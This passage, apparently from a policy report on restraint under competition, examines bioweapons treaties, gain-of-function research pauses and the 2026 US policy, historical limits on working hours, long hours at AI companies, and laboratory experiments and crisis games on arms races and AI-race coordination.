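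Outsiders took a long time to discover the Soviet programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years. The US government suspected a violation, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the process stalled within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

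The Soviet Union did not comply, and other countries could not find the violation in time, so two premises of the case against restraint held completely. The premise that falling behind is very harmful did not hold in the same way. The United States had no biological weapons for well over a decade while the Soviet Union was building them, and the gap did it no visible harm, probably because it could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The people who died were Soviet citizens living downwind of a Soviet plant. A country without a nuclear deterrent could not have counted on the same result.

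### American biodefence in 2001

In September 2001, the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from equipment bought on the open market, to learn whether anyone would notice. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to recreate a modified germ that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine still worked against it. The United States had not mentioned these projects in its yearly declarations.

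American officials said all three projects were defensive and therefore lawful. Each did answer a sensible question about a threat. But American inspectors who found the same projects in Russia would probably have called them evidence of a weapons programme. The bomb was the hardest to justify, because it fell under the clause on weapons and delivery equipment, and government lawyers had disagreed about whether the treaty allowed it.

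The United States had once opposed letting countries settle such questions for themselves. When Switzerland ratified the treaty, it reserved the right to decide which equipment the ban covered, and the US government objected, as ICRC recounts. It considered equipment banned if its design allowed only the prohibited use, or if its makers intended it to be capable of that use. By that test, a working model of a biological bomb would need a good explanation, and in 2001 only the US government had heard the explanation.

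Weeks after the disclosures, someone posted letters containing anthrax, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial, and a panel of the National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, both the anthrax and the attacker came from the biodefence programme. The government responded by spending far more on biodefence, which gave many more people access to dangerous germs.

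The ambiguity has also made accusations easy. In 2022, Russia claimed that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. Russia's case was weak, but the treaty provided no trusted inspector who could refute it.

### The halt to H5N1 work

The parties to the treaty feared each other, whereas influenza researchers mostly say they fear natural viruses. Such viruses are like an outsider that never signed, because no agreement between laboratories will slow their evolution.

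In late 2011, news emerged that teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. Critics feared that there would be an accident or that somebody would copy the work. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day pause in research on making H5N1 more transmissible, to give governments and the public time to discuss the research.

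The pause lasted a year, but it set the two teams back less than its length suggests, because they had already finished the disputed experiments and journals published both papers during the pause. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over. They argued that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature, that the benefits of studying it outweighed the risks, and that they had a responsibility to public health to resume. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules to wait. One of these was the United States, which issued its rules the following month.

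Anthony Fauci, then head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, had made a similar argument during the pause. He wrote in 2012 that a natural pandemic was more likely than a laboratory one, and that "the need to stay ahead of such a threat" was a primary reason to do experiments that might look risky. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments for years, quotes this passage in *The Fauci factor* and rejects it. He objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments began, and that they could not predict the next pandemic, which was caused by a coronavirus.

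The next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus, which shows how hard prediction is but is little evidence of how useful the work would be if H5N1 did start to spread among people. Supporters say that knowing which changes are dangerous helps health agencies recognise them in samples from animals. A better test is whether other work could provide the same protection. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun in August 2026 that the country needs this kind of research to fight pandemics. In reply, Wain-Hobson asked in *Headwinds and harm* for one example of a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that had come from making a virus more dangerous. He agrees that failing to study dangerous natural viruses would be a dereliction of duty. When Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that the virus spread between people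 only with difficulty.

He thinks preparedness requires studying existing viruses but not making more dangerous ones, so a ban on making them would do it little harm. Lipkin and Fischhoff think some of the needed knowledge comes only from changing the virus. Whether preparedness requires such changes may vary by project. Who makes that judgment also matters for restraint, and in January 2013 the researchers whose own work had stopped made it.

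### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014, US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October, the government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily. These experiments are called gain-of-function research, though the term also covers much harmless work.

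The head of the agency funding a project could exempt it from this pause if the work was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security. When the pause ended, officials said the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 to resume. The other 11, eight on influenza and three on MERS, stayed ineligible for funding until December 2017.

Several of the exempted projects concerned MERS, which was then killing people in the Middle East. Researchers wanted laboratory animals to test treatments in, and making a virus infect a new animal could count as the kind of change the pause covered. The exception was meant for cases like this. But the agency that decided what was urgent had also chosen to fund the work, and it did not have to convince anyone outside the government.

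The rules that replaced the pause required case-by-case approval. Before NIH could fund a project likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus, a panel in the Department of Health and Human Services, its parent department, had to weigh the risks and benefits. The rules did not cover surveillance of natural viruses or ordinary vaccine production. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, and the department did not publish the reviewers' names. Outsiders could not easily tell whether few projects were dangerous enough to need review or officials were reading the definition narrowly.

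### The suspension of 2025 and the policy of 2026

Institutions had prepared for a broader policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for preventing catastrophe while "maintaining readiness against biological threats". Agencies had to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete, and officials had 120 days to write it. Agencies could make exceptions but had to report each one to the White House science office for review.

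In June, NIH said it would end support for such projects in countries of concern, such as China, and in places with inadequate oversight, and would suspend the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

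On 28 July 2026, more than ten months late, the White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. The policy bans federal funding for research that could have "significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a germ more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and reviving an extinct one. The policy applies to any biological agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes it as a ban on experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

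A project that might lead to one of these outcomes, but is less likely to, can still receive funding. A new review body must first examine it and, normally within 90 days, recommend to the funding agency whether to go ahead. An agency head can ask for an answer within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work either responds to a declared health or agricultural emergency or is critical to national security. Unlike the 2014 exception, this route only speeds up the review. As written, it does not let an agency fund research in the banned category, even in an emergency.

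Officials have more room to decide what the policy bans than this suggests. The policy does not prohibit developing medical countermeasures, and under a footnote, officials should weigh a project's contribution to them against its possible harm. An official who rates the medical benefit highly could decide that a project falls outside the banned category and needs no exemption. What Article I bans also depends partly on purpose. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters quoted by Huxiu that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it was intended to chill all research on infectious disease.

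Enforcement starts with the scientists, who must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. The review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not covered. If it audited a quarter of them at random each year, a laboratory that made one false statement would have a 25% chance of having it audited, and one that made four would have a 68% chance of having at least one audited (1 − 0.75⁴). An auditor would still have to recognise a misleading description. The penalties, which include up to five years without federal life sciences funding, should deter a university even if the chance of being caught is modest, but they matter much less to a company that receives no federal money.

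Private research is the largest gap. The 2025 order called for a strategy, due within 180 days, to control it, but the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* notes that the deadline, 1 November 2025, has passed. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law. It also exempts purely computational work unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. Work could shift to areas the limits do not cover, just as navies built cruisers when they could not build battleships.

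According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once the review body exists and agencies have published their guidance. The policy's 90- and 120-day deadlines for these steps passed in October and November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still showed no NIH guidance on the policy and told institutions to keep watching for it. The suspension, which officials had tied to a 120-day task, was still in force more than a year and a half after the order.

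### What makes an exemption narrow

Exemptions can make restraint acceptable by removing the strongest objections to it. Few governments would have signed a treaty that banned vaccine research, and the 2014 pause would have been hard to defend if it had blocked the search for a MERS treatment during an outbreak. Exemptions can also make restraint ineffective if the people who want to do the forbidden work decide for themselves that it is protective.

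The funding pause moderately supports the more favourable view. NIH exempted ten projects, almost half of the total, but kept the others paused for three years, so the exemptions did not undo the pause. NIH did not publish its reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether all ten projects were urgent.

The treaty's record is more mixed. Soviet officials did not need the exemption to justify their programme to themselves, and they would probably have broken an absolute ban too. But the exemption gave them a believable cover, since a country may openly run large vaccine plants. It also let the United States do work that looked suspicious from outside. An open exemption may therefore do more to hide cheating than to encourage it, and the resulting uncertainty weakens an agreement even when everyone complies.

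The exemptions differ in who has to declare the need, who reviews the claim and when the permission runs out.

| | What a party or agency must show | Who decides | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | A peaceful purpose, but only if challenged | Each government for itself | Never |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Urgent need for health or national security | Head of the funding agency | No set date |
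| Suspension, 2025 | No stated test | Agency head, with White House review | No set date |
| 2026 policy, emergency route | A declared emergency and benefits above risks | Funding agency, advised by the review body | No set date |
| 2026 policy, security route | Work critical to national security and benefits above risks | Funding agency, advised by the review body | No set date |

The emergency exemption in the 2026 policy depends on a public declaration of an event that others can see, such as an epidemic, which an agency cannot easily invent. The national security exemption is easier to apply broadly, because an agency can describe a wide range of work as critical to national security and secrecy may prevent anyone from challenging that description. Both exemptions go through the same review.

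Outside review matters because the people closest to the work have the most to lose from stopping it. The 2026 review body improves on the 2014 arrangement because it must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year. But the funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and it only makes recommendations. An American panel reviewing an American laboratory may reassure Americans, but the Russian or Chinese government would not see it as outside review and would have little reason to be reassured. The release clause of the 1936 naval treaty handled this better, since it required a party to consult its rivals before departing from the treaty's limits.

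None of these exemptions has a time limit. With a limit, somebody would have to justify the exemption again once the emergency had passed, which would keep a temporary permission from becoming a permanent programme. A limit would do less to contain knowledge, because a laboratory that destroys a virus still cannot take back the results it has published. Review of research therefore has to come before the experiment, but in 2011 the serious debate about H5N1 began only after both teams had their results.

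Pauses also need credible end dates. The H5N1 researchers planned to stop for 60 days but stopped for a year, and the 2025 suspension lasted several times as long as scheduled. Scientists who have seen this have good reason to resist the next short pause, or to ask for a broad exemption before agreeing to it.

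## Limits on working hours in times of rearmament

A limit on working hours slows all of a country's industry a little, including its weapons factories, whereas the pauses in virus research stopped particular experiments. The limit raises the same collective action problem, because a country that shortens its working week alone may lose business to countries that don't, even if they would all like shorter hours.

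### The hours convention of 1919

The International Labour Organization (ILO) sets labour standards by treaty. In 1919, its founders argued in the preamble to the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* that a nation that fails to adopt humane working conditions is "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve theirs. European governments also hoped that common rules would reduce the risk of economic war, according to E-International Relations. Another motive was fear of revolution. According to 1914-1918-online, the drafters worked quickly in early 1919, while revolutionaries in Hungary and Bavaria were trying to set up soviet republics.

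Delegates to the ILO's first conference, held in Washington in autumn 1919, voted 82 to 2 for a treaty on industrial hours. *International Labor Convention (No. 1) Limiting the Hours of Work* (1919) limited work to eight hours a day and 48 a week in mines, factories, construction and transport. Workers in plants that had to run continuously could average 56 hours a week. Governments could allow temporary overtime at busy periods after consulting employers and unions, and employers had to pay at least a quarter extra for it. The weekly limit was 57 hours in Japan (60 in raw silk) and 60 in India, while China, Persia and Siam had no limit for the time being.

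Cheating would have been fairly easy to notice, because employers had to post their working hours on the wall and record overtime, and every worker knew when the shift ended. Such monitoring reveals few military secrets, so it largely avoids the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

A release clause in the convention also let any government suspend it "in the event of war or other emergency endangering the national safety". The government that wanted longer hours decided for itself whether there was an emergency. Unlike the later naval treaty of 1936, the convention required no consultation or waiting period, and it put no time limit on a suspension.

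### Why the large industrial states held back

By March 1938, 18 countries had ratified the convention outright, including Belgium, Canada, Czechoslovakia, India and Spain, according to a list in Hansard (1938). Four others had ratified it but would apply it only once certain other countries had joined. France required Germany and Britain to ratify, and Italy required those two as well as Belgium, France and Switzerland. Austria required Europe's main industrial states and its own trading neighbours, and Latvia required any three of the main industrial states.

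A conditional promise is a sensible move in a stag hunt, because a country that makes one never has to slow down alone. But it lets the most reluctant country decide the outcome. Germany and Britain did not ratify, so the French and Italian promises had no effect.

Tom Shaw, a former Labour minister who had chaired the commission on hours in Washington, described Britain's retreat from the hours convention in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1929). By his account, the government first objected that an agreement between the railway companies and their workers might not fit the convention. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin had said that Britain would ratify if labour ministers could agree on what the terms meant, and they did so at a conference the government held in London in 1926. The following year the employers' confederation came out against the convention. The government then raised more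 than a dozen new difficulties at the ILO in Geneva, where no other government supported it.

Some opponents of ratifying argued that Britain would keep its word and other countries would not. Victor Cazalet, a Conservative who wanted to ratify, replied that newspapers, trade unions and the ILO would expose any cheating. He added that 95% of British industries already met the terms, so Britain could hardly lose. Another member pointed out that miners worked longer, but if Cazalet was even roughly right, fear of being cheated does not explain the refusal very well. The Liberal Percy Harris thought employers wanted to keep hours to bargain with in wage talks. Shaw, Cazalet and Harris all criticised the policy, but the timing of the employers' intervention fits Harris's explanation.

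Ten years later, governments did cite military readiness. Wairarapa Times-Age's *Forty-Hour Week* (1939) reported that the ILO had asked 56 governments about a general 40-hour week and that 31 did not answer. Of the 25 that answered, seven were in favour, nine opposed any cut below 48 hours, and nine liked the principle but could not consider it then. According to the ILO's report, quoted in Wairarapa Times-Age's *Hours of Work* (1939), governments obviously wished "to remain free" to meet sudden demands of military and economic defence. The ILO's conference that summer postponed the question.

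An emergency clause would not have given governments all of this freedom, because a country has to build its weapons before the emergency arrives, and declaring one early would alarm its neighbours. The clause would not have helped with economic competition either. Employers' delegates had warned in 1938 that a shorter week would be economic suicide for many countries while German factories worked long hours.

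### France's 40-hour week

In June 1936, just after the left-wing Popular Front won an election, 1.8 million French workers went on strike. Léon Blum's new government responded with a law cutting the working week from 48 hours to 40. Weekly pay stayed the same, so an hour of work cost 20% more. Blum hoped employers would hire the unemployed to make up the lost time.

Germany had sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936 and was rearming quickly. Its factory inspectors reported that ten-hour days were common in metalworking and machine-building that year, and that in exceptional cases people worked up to 72 hours a week. France was therefore slowing down alone. Blum's government took defence seriously, and in September it began a 14-billion-franc arms programme, more than the army had asked for.

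The law reached different industries at different times, mostly for administrative reasons such as the need to survey workplaces. In *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression*, Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland (2015) compared industries already under the law with those not yet covered. They estimate that the law cut an industry's output by about 5% immediately and perhaps 15% in all. France's total industrial production followed a similar pattern, rising 12% in the nine months after the government devalued the franc in September 1936, then falling back from the middle of 1937, when the law was fully in force.

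Some historians explain the stagnation differently. Antoine Prost emphasises the collapse of factory discipline after the strikes, while Julian Jackson and others blame weak business confidence and capital flight. Cohen-Setton and colleagues reply that poor discipline cannot explain why output first rose and then fell, and that share prices climbed after the devaluation to their highest level since early 1932. Their comparison between industries is better evidence than the timing alone, because economy-wide trouble should not have followed the dates on which the law took effect in each industry. They also distrust Alfred Sauvy, the law's best-known critic, because he had advised the government to relax it, but some of their production figures come from data he helped to compile.

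These estimates are for industry in general, and since the war people have argued about the effect on weapons production. In 1942 the Vichy government put Blum on trial at Riom, partly for weakening the country's defences with the 40-hour law. Blum defended his record by pointing to how much his government had spent on arms. The historian Robert Frankenstein, in *Le prix du réarmement français* (1982), put much of the blame for rearmament's slow start on old factories and a shortage of modern machine tools.

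French governments came to see the law as an obstacle. An arbitration award in April 1938 let aircraft factories work 45 hours a week. In August Prime Minister Édouard Daladier said on the radio that France had to go back to work. In November, six weeks after the Munich agreement, his finance minister Paul Reynaud issued decrees that kept 40 hours as the nominal week but made overtime much cheaper and easier for employers to impose. Workers who refused overtime on defence contracts could lose their jobs. The unions called a general strike for 30 November, and it failed.

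Aircraft production then rose several-fold within a year. Longer hours cannot explain most of that increase, because going from 40 hours to 48 adds only 20% to working time. New machines, more workers and much larger orders must have contributed most of the rest. The gain from longer hours could have exceeded 20% where a few skilled toolmakers were holding up everyone else. Because the decrees applied to all industries at once and came less than a year before the war, Cohen-Setton and colleagues could not isolate their effect. France probably built somewhat fewer weapons because of the law, mainly in 1938, when the orders had arrived and skilled workers were scarce, but the law is unlikely to have been the main reason France was behind.

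### How much the extra hours produced

Blum's law shortened a working week that was already fairly moderate. By comparison, British munition workers in the First World War worked 60 to 100 hours a week, according to Government Executive's *You Really Can Work Longer Hours Without Killing Your Productivity* (2014). Even in 1916, the British government thought these hours excessive, and its Health of Munition Workers Committee was looking for ways to make the factories more efficient.

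In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, the economist John Pencavel (2014) re-examined records of these workers, most of whom were women. Up to a threshold, their output was proportional to their hours. Above it, each additional hour added less than the one before. Big Think reports that the threshold was about 49 hours a week and that workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

These figures suggest that cutting the week from 56 hours to 48 would reduce a worker's output by at most about 14%, since 48 is 86% of 56 and the hours after the 49th are less productive than the earlier ones. The maximum loss from cutting a 70-hour week to 48 would be about the same, because 70 hours yielded little more output than 56.

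| Change in the working week | Working time lost | Output lost per worker |
|---|---|---|
| From 70 hours to 48 | 31% | About 14% at most |
| From 48 hours to 40 | 17% | About 17% |

The second row assumes that Pencavel's proportional relationship also holds in other factories. The French estimate of up to 15% is close to that row's figure, although French industry made many things besides munitions.

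Preparedness seems to depend little on working weeks well above 50 hours. A munitions factory that kept to the 48-hour limit in the 1919 convention would have fallen only slightly behind a rival that worked its staff for 70 hours, and it could have made up the difference by hiring about a sixth more workers. Three eight-hour shifts could have kept its machines running around the clock. Below about 49 hours, output falls in proportion to hours unless the country has more trained people to hire, and France was short of them in 1938.

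Rested workers are also a reserve for emergencies. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel examined whether a long week leaves too little time to recover, so that the next week's work suffers. If so, rested workers get more done in a long week than workers who have kept up the same hours for months, which is a reason to save long hours for when they are needed.

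The 49-hour threshold is uncertain. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* explains that Pencavel chose 49 partly because 48 hours became the international standard after the war, although he tried other values and 49 fitted best. He cautions that the threshold may be higher for other workers. It could also be lower, or there may be no sharp threshold. The article compares his results with a study of Dutch call-centre agents, who worked at most about 43 hours a week and may have been tiring well before that point.

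### Longer hours for defence today

In 2023, Denmark's parliament voted 95 to 68 to abolish Great Prayer Day, a public holiday since the 17th century, starting in 2024. The government expected this to raise three billion kroner a year, according to BBC's *Denmark scraps public holiday to boost defence budget*, and wanted the money to help bring defence spending up to NATO's target of 2% of GDP by 2030. The estimate was based on 7.4 more hours of work per person, according to Malay Mail (2023).

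A poll in The Copenhagen Post's *Bun in the oven* (2023) found that seven in ten Danes were opposed, and some 50,000 people protested in Copenhagen. Trade unions objected, as did all ten bishops of the national church, who thought the state was interfering in the church's internal affairs.

According to DKNyt's *Nu er det vedtaget bededag afskaffes fra næste år*, economists also doubted that the extra revenue would last, but the Finance Ministry disagreed. DKNyt's *Ekstra udgifter reducerer gevinst ved at sløjfe store bededag* listed new public costs, including 140 million kroner for an extra day of childcare, 40 million for sick pay and, from 2026, 700 million a year in higher welfare payments. These total 880 million, or 29% of the expected gain, though the government hoped to negotiate away the largest.

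Few of the extra hours went into making weapons. Most Danes worked one more day in their usual jobs, worth about 0.45% of a year's pay, and the state took a share in tax. Denmark could have raised the same money in other ways. Ministers first justified the change on grounds of preparedness, but once critics called the link between a holiday and defence odd, they said that the money would also pay for welfare and the green transition. The dispute continued after the vote, and in April 2026 the Danish People's Party's Morten Messerschmidt and others proposed restoring the holiday, according to Folketingstidende (2026), the parliamentary record.

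The European Union's Working Time Directive caps the average week at 48 hours, with exceptions, a limit much like the one of 1919. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a set of measures to speed up defence production. The law firm PLMJ reports that the Commission urged countries to use the directive's existing exceptions for defence work at times of high demand. The union federation industriAll Europe replied that the directive and collective agreements already left enough room for real emergencies, and that "defence readiness" was too vague a reason to go further. It made a similar complaint about another EU defence regulation, under which officials could limit workers' rights after declaring a supply crisis on loosely defined grounds.

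PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Simplification* reports that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, later reached a provisional deal on parts of the package. By early November 2026, the automated tracker BILL listed one of the package's laws, on defence investment and industry, as adopted. PLMJ describes the advice on working time as relying on existing exceptions, so it did not depend on the new laws passing. The advice's effect will depend on how readily national governments decide that demand is high enough.

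### Working hours at AI companies

People at some AI companies work hours closer to those of the munition workers. In July 2025, Wired described American AI start-ups adopting "996", a Chinese schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, or 72 hours including breaks. That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that some researchers and executives at leading AI companies were working 80 to 100 hours a week. These accounts come from selected people, some of whom have reason to advertise their dedication, so they do not establish what is typical.

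Companies mostly attribute their long hours to competition with one another and the chance to be first. In a memo that the New York Times reported in February 2025, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that the final race to AGI was under way. He called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity and warned that working much longer could cause burnout. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did cite China, saying on a podcast in September 2025 that American technology workers were competing with people who worked 996 (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), although he noted that the schedule was illegal there. China's Supreme People's Court had said so in 2021. Not every successful Chinese company relies on such hours. Former employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models alarmed American investors in early 2025, told Reuters that its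 staff usually worked eight-hour days.

Nobody has published a curve like Pencavel's for AI researchers. Their output is harder to measure than that of shell makers, and a tired researcher can waste a lot of computing time with one bad decision. If the curve is similar, the last 20 hours of an 80-hour week add little. A company that is nearly level with its rivals may still consider those hours worthwhile, since a small gain could put it ahead.

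The same curve limits what an agreement on hours could achieve. If very long weeks add little output, companies could give them up without falling far behind a competitor outside the agreement, but AI development would not slow much either. The main benefit might be that the people making safety decisions would be less tired. A company could also leave more of the work to AI systems, which do not need rest.

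An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2025 shows why a company might hesitate to give its staff a break while competitors keep working. Many of OpenAI's staff had been working 80 hours a week, according to Wired, and the company planned to shut down for most of a week so that they could recover. Meta was trying to hire OpenAI's researchers at the time, and one OpenAI leader warned colleagues that Meta knew about the break and would use it to press them for quick decisions. This would be less of a worry if the main AI companies closed in the same week, and employees would soon notice if one of them stayed open.

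## Experiments, crisis games and opinion surveys

When a company or government refuses to slow down, it is hard to tell whether fear of being unready was the reason, because many other factors are present. Experimenters can change one condition and hold the others fixed. Crisis games offer less control but have experienced players and a realistic story. Survey respondents give their views on real policies, but they face no consequences for their answers.

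### An arms race between students

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, paired 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia for a game of 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. In any round, a player could also pay AU$1.50 to strike the other. If the attacker had more rockets, the victim lost everything earned so far and 90% of later earnings, and could not strike back. If the two had the same number, the strike ruined both, and if the attacker had fewer, it ruined only the attacker.

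Because the attacker took nothing from the victim, two players who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would never have bought a rocket or struck. But the students did both. They played four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets, per player |
|---|---|---|
| Each sees the other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
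| Visible, and one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| The same head start, plus trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

In the first version, falling behind was dangerous. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and stayed level. In the other 17, one player got ahead, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, nine of them as soon as the leader was one rocket ahead. Keeping up was expensive. In the pairs that stayed at peace, each player spent an average of AU$10.38 out of a possible AU$12.

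Fear was probably not the only motive. Three players struck in the last round, when their victims could no longer threaten them, and Abbink and colleagues compare this to the spite seen in other experiments. The experimenters also designed strikes to be ruinous, so the result cannot show how much a country would lose by falling behind in AI.

Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, and one of the three attackers later said the strike had been a mistake. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point without either player knowing it, and no strike followed. This supports Coe and Vaynman's view that inspection can be dangerous when it reveals weakness. But players still spent as much on rockets as before. An agreement to slow down would need inspectors who can confirm that a party has stopped buying rockets without revealing how many it has.

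The small head start had the worst effect. Half a rocket is enough to strike safely, but the lead disappears as soon as the other player buys a rocket, so a nervous leader has a reason to strike at once. Nine leaders did so in the first round. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart, whereas seven of the nine peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A moderate lead also made restraint harder than a large one in the model by Roussel and colleagues. The experiment gives less support for this than these counts suggest, because the players created the larger gaps themselves and the peaceful pairs may simply have contained calmer people.

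In the version with trade, the two players could also divide AU$7 between them in each round, and a strike ended the trading for good. Jervis recommended this kind of arrangement, in which each side would lose a great deal if cooperation collapsed. Strikes occurred in 27% of pairs with trade, compared with 70% without it, but players spent no less on rockets, so trade did not slow the arms race.

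Each rocket protected its owner and threatened the other player, as most weapons do in the upper row of Jervis's table. Players could not buy a shield that protected them without threatening the other player. A version that offered shields, or one that let players first agree not to buy rockets, would test more directly whether preparedness can support restraint.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

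In Abbink's game the only danger came from the other player. AI also poses a danger to all parties together, and Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied that kind of danger in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. They divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, costing €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

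In some groups, students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 each. In others, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200 and that a computerised spinning wheel would pick it after they had contributed. The size of the loss was also uncertain in half of the groups, where it could be anything from €10 to €20. Before contributing, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

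The uncertain threshold turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. With a known threshold of 150, a student who expects the others to give 15 chips each should do the same, because giving five fewer would save €5 and cost €15. With a threshold that could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary benefit. An expensive chip costs €1, so no student gains by giving one alone, even though it is worth €2 to the group.

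| | Known threshold, fixed loss | Known threshold, uncertain loss | Uncertain threshold, fixed loss | Both uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 149 | 166 | 167 |
| Average pledged by a group | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average contributed by a group | 151 | 156 | 77 | 80 |
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Students who faced an uncertain threshold pledged more than those who knew the threshold, but gave about half as much. When the threshold was known, 98% of students gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one person had broken a pledge. When it was uncertain, roughly four in five gave less than they had pledged. All the students came from the same university, so character probably doesn't explain the difference. The first premise of the case against slowing down concerns whether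 rivals will comply, and that seems to depend a great deal on whether the agreement gives them a reason to.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. People who disagree about how bad losing control of AI would be might therefore still cooperate if they agreed on where the danger began. But nobody can currently say which level of capability would be too much, so governments considering a slowdown are closer to the groups that failed.

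Better measurement could help, but only if it narrows the range a lot. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a threshold and fail when it was above it, and their experiments supported this. With the payoffs of the first experiment, that threshold would be a range about 16 chips wide. At that width, one chip reduces each student's expected loss by about €0.95, which together with the ordinary benefit of €0.05 just covers its price. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore achieve little.

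*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* finds that groups facing an uncertain danger threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none. The Magdeburg students also knew the odds, whereas nobody knows them for AI. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies find that groups do better when they know the odds, while others find no significant effect. When a game lasts several rounds, groups cope better if some members show early that they are willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. This favours starting an agreement with small, visible steps.

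The levels in these experiments are not forecasts for states, so the 45% of student pairs that ended in a strike does not indicate how often two states would fight. The Monash students earned an average of AU$31.50 (about US$24) for an hour's work, and the Magdeburg students received an extra €20 so that nobody could lose money overall. A government that misjudges a rival may get its own citizens killed, which could make it either more careful or more afraid. It also has intelligence agencies and years of dealings with the same rival.

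The differences between versions are more informative. The students in each version came from the same pool and played for similar stakes, so the rule changes probably caused the differences. The reasons behind them, such as the risk of striking a rival of unknown strength, also apply to states. But the experiments cannot rule out that a state may face other pressures that outweigh these reasons.

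### Crisis games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Tencent. In 2024, after running the game 43 times over four years, its facilitators concluded that races between the teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These conclusions rest on what the facilitators observed, and the game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Its designers decided how dangerous a race would be, so the frequency of disasters in the game reflects their beliefs more than the actual risk. The players' choices are better evidence, because the rules do not fully determine them.

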